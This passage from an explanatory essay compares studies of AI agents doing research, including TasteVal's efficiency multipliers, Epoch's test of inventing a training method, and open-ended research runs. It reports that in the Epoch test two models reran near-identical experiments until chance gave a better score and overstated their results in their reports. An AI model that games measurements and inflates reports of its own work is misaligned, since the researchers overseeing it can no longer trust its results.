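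Krenn's programs search for designs that score well in simulation against a stated objective. This has led to devices nobody foresaw, but it doesn't involve training an agent by reward. In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues used reward in a simulator to train a network to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place in a fusion reactor. The network then controlled the real reactor in Lausanne with no further training. The researchers used penalties to keep it away from conditions that their simulator modelled poorly. They also chose the plasma shapes themselves, so the project is better evidence that a trained policy can work outside its simulator than that it can invent something new.

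### Research with and without a score

A research project may have a clear score, a noisy one or none at all, so research can show what happens as the score gets worse. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight AI research tasks with clear scores, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

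The measure was an efficiency multiplier, which is 2 if an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to check, and scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method and the running scores on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores. In almost every run, the model devised a substitute test. This suggests that a capable agent can partly make up for a missing score, although it would then depend on its guess about what the supervisor wanted.

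High scores on these tasks didn't require much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submissions with the published literature. Nearly all tuned or combined known methods, a few changed a component, and none included a new one. The human experts' submissions didn't include a new component either, so the tasks can't show that people are more inventive than models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did require something new. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing to develop a better way of training language models, without internet access. Their results were judged against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). If a program written by a language model crashes, this method shows the model the error message, has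 it reassess each token of its original attempt, and then trains it towards that reassessment. A failed attempt can therefore provide feedback on every token, whereas ordinary outcome reward gives the whole attempt a single zero.

Neither model invented a method nearly as good as the human one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied known techniques to get there. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports.

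The score in this test was explicit, but each measurement was noisy and took a lot of computing. If a training run took ten hours, comparing two methods with 64 runs each would use 1,280 of the 3,000 hours. Epoch also tested newer models that had apparently memorised the paper, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None matched the original result, so the difficulty lay in carrying out a good idea as well as in finding and testing one.

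In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no numerical score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

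The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. They then abandoned the ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each spent less than half of its budget for running the model.

The agents could get reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews might mean the model could recognise bad research more easily than produce good research. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

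There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. But another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the failures weren't limited to one model.

These studies are compatible with *TasteVal*, partly because they tested different models. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 4.8 a multiplier of 0.84, somewhat below their best experts, so Opus 5.5's success doesn't contradict the earlier model's failure. The human standards differed even more, since *TasteVal*'s experts had at most five days, while the other two studies compared agents with completed human projects that had produced something worth submitting. Many good researchers would also fail to invent a leading training method in a week.

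The studies also tested different skills. An agent can do well on *TasteVal* by choosing the next experiment sensibly, since the score soon reveals most of its mistakes. In an open-ended project, it must also decide what would count as an answer and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was too small. Jaffe and Sherburn saw signs that even strong models struggle with such judgments. The best experts in their study first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed.

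*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that human judges aren't overlooking many good ideas from models. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human research communities. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. That figure alone would prove little, because an unanticipated strategy wouldn't match them either. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The experts could have missed a few brilliant ones, as the commentators nearly missed Move 37, but they probably didn't miss many. *InnoGym* tested agents on 18 engineering and scientific tasks. Some agents produced novel approaches, but these were too unreliable to improve the results much.

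Agents can still speed up research that they can't do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, which means they supply much of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

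### Which feature limits transfer

The main obstacle changes from one field to the next.

| Problem | Source of the score | Cost of a trial | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying small matrices | An exact count or a measured speed | A short computation | The number of possible methods |
| A famous theorem | An exact verdict on a finished proof | Long work by many agents | The agents' ability to judge partial progress |
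| A quantum-optics experiment | A calculation from well-tested physics | A short computation, then a laboratory test | Understanding the result |
| A gravitational-wave detector | A detailed simulation | Heavy computing, then years of building | Trust in the simulator |
| A new training method | A noisy measurement | Hours of computing | The agents' ability and the price of trials |
| An open research question | Experts' judgement | Days or months | The missing score and the agents' judgement |

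Published successes come disproportionately from the upper rows because, as Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. The rows also differ in several ways at once, so experiments that changed one thing at a time are more informative about causes than comparisons between rows. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, a strong model lost about half its efficiency but could still make progress. Epoch's agents still fell short after being given the missing idea. So for AI research in 2026, the agents' ability seems to be at least as serious a limit as the score.

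Better ability can make up for expensive trials, but so far only slightly. In the example at the start of this section, a physical test cost a million times as much as a simulated one. An agent that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert makes up very little of that difference. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this multiplier had been doubling every three months for the best models since December 2025. They measured it only on quick, clearly scored tasks, and the pace may not last. Even if it did, closing a gap of a million would take almost five years.

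A good simulator closes the same gap immediately for the parts of the problem it models correctly. Engineers can calculate the forces in a truss about as reliably as Krenn can calculate the path of light, so a modest number of physical tests could confirm a design found in simulation. But simulation won't reveal that a joint loosens after twenty years of traffic unless the simulator includes the process responsible.
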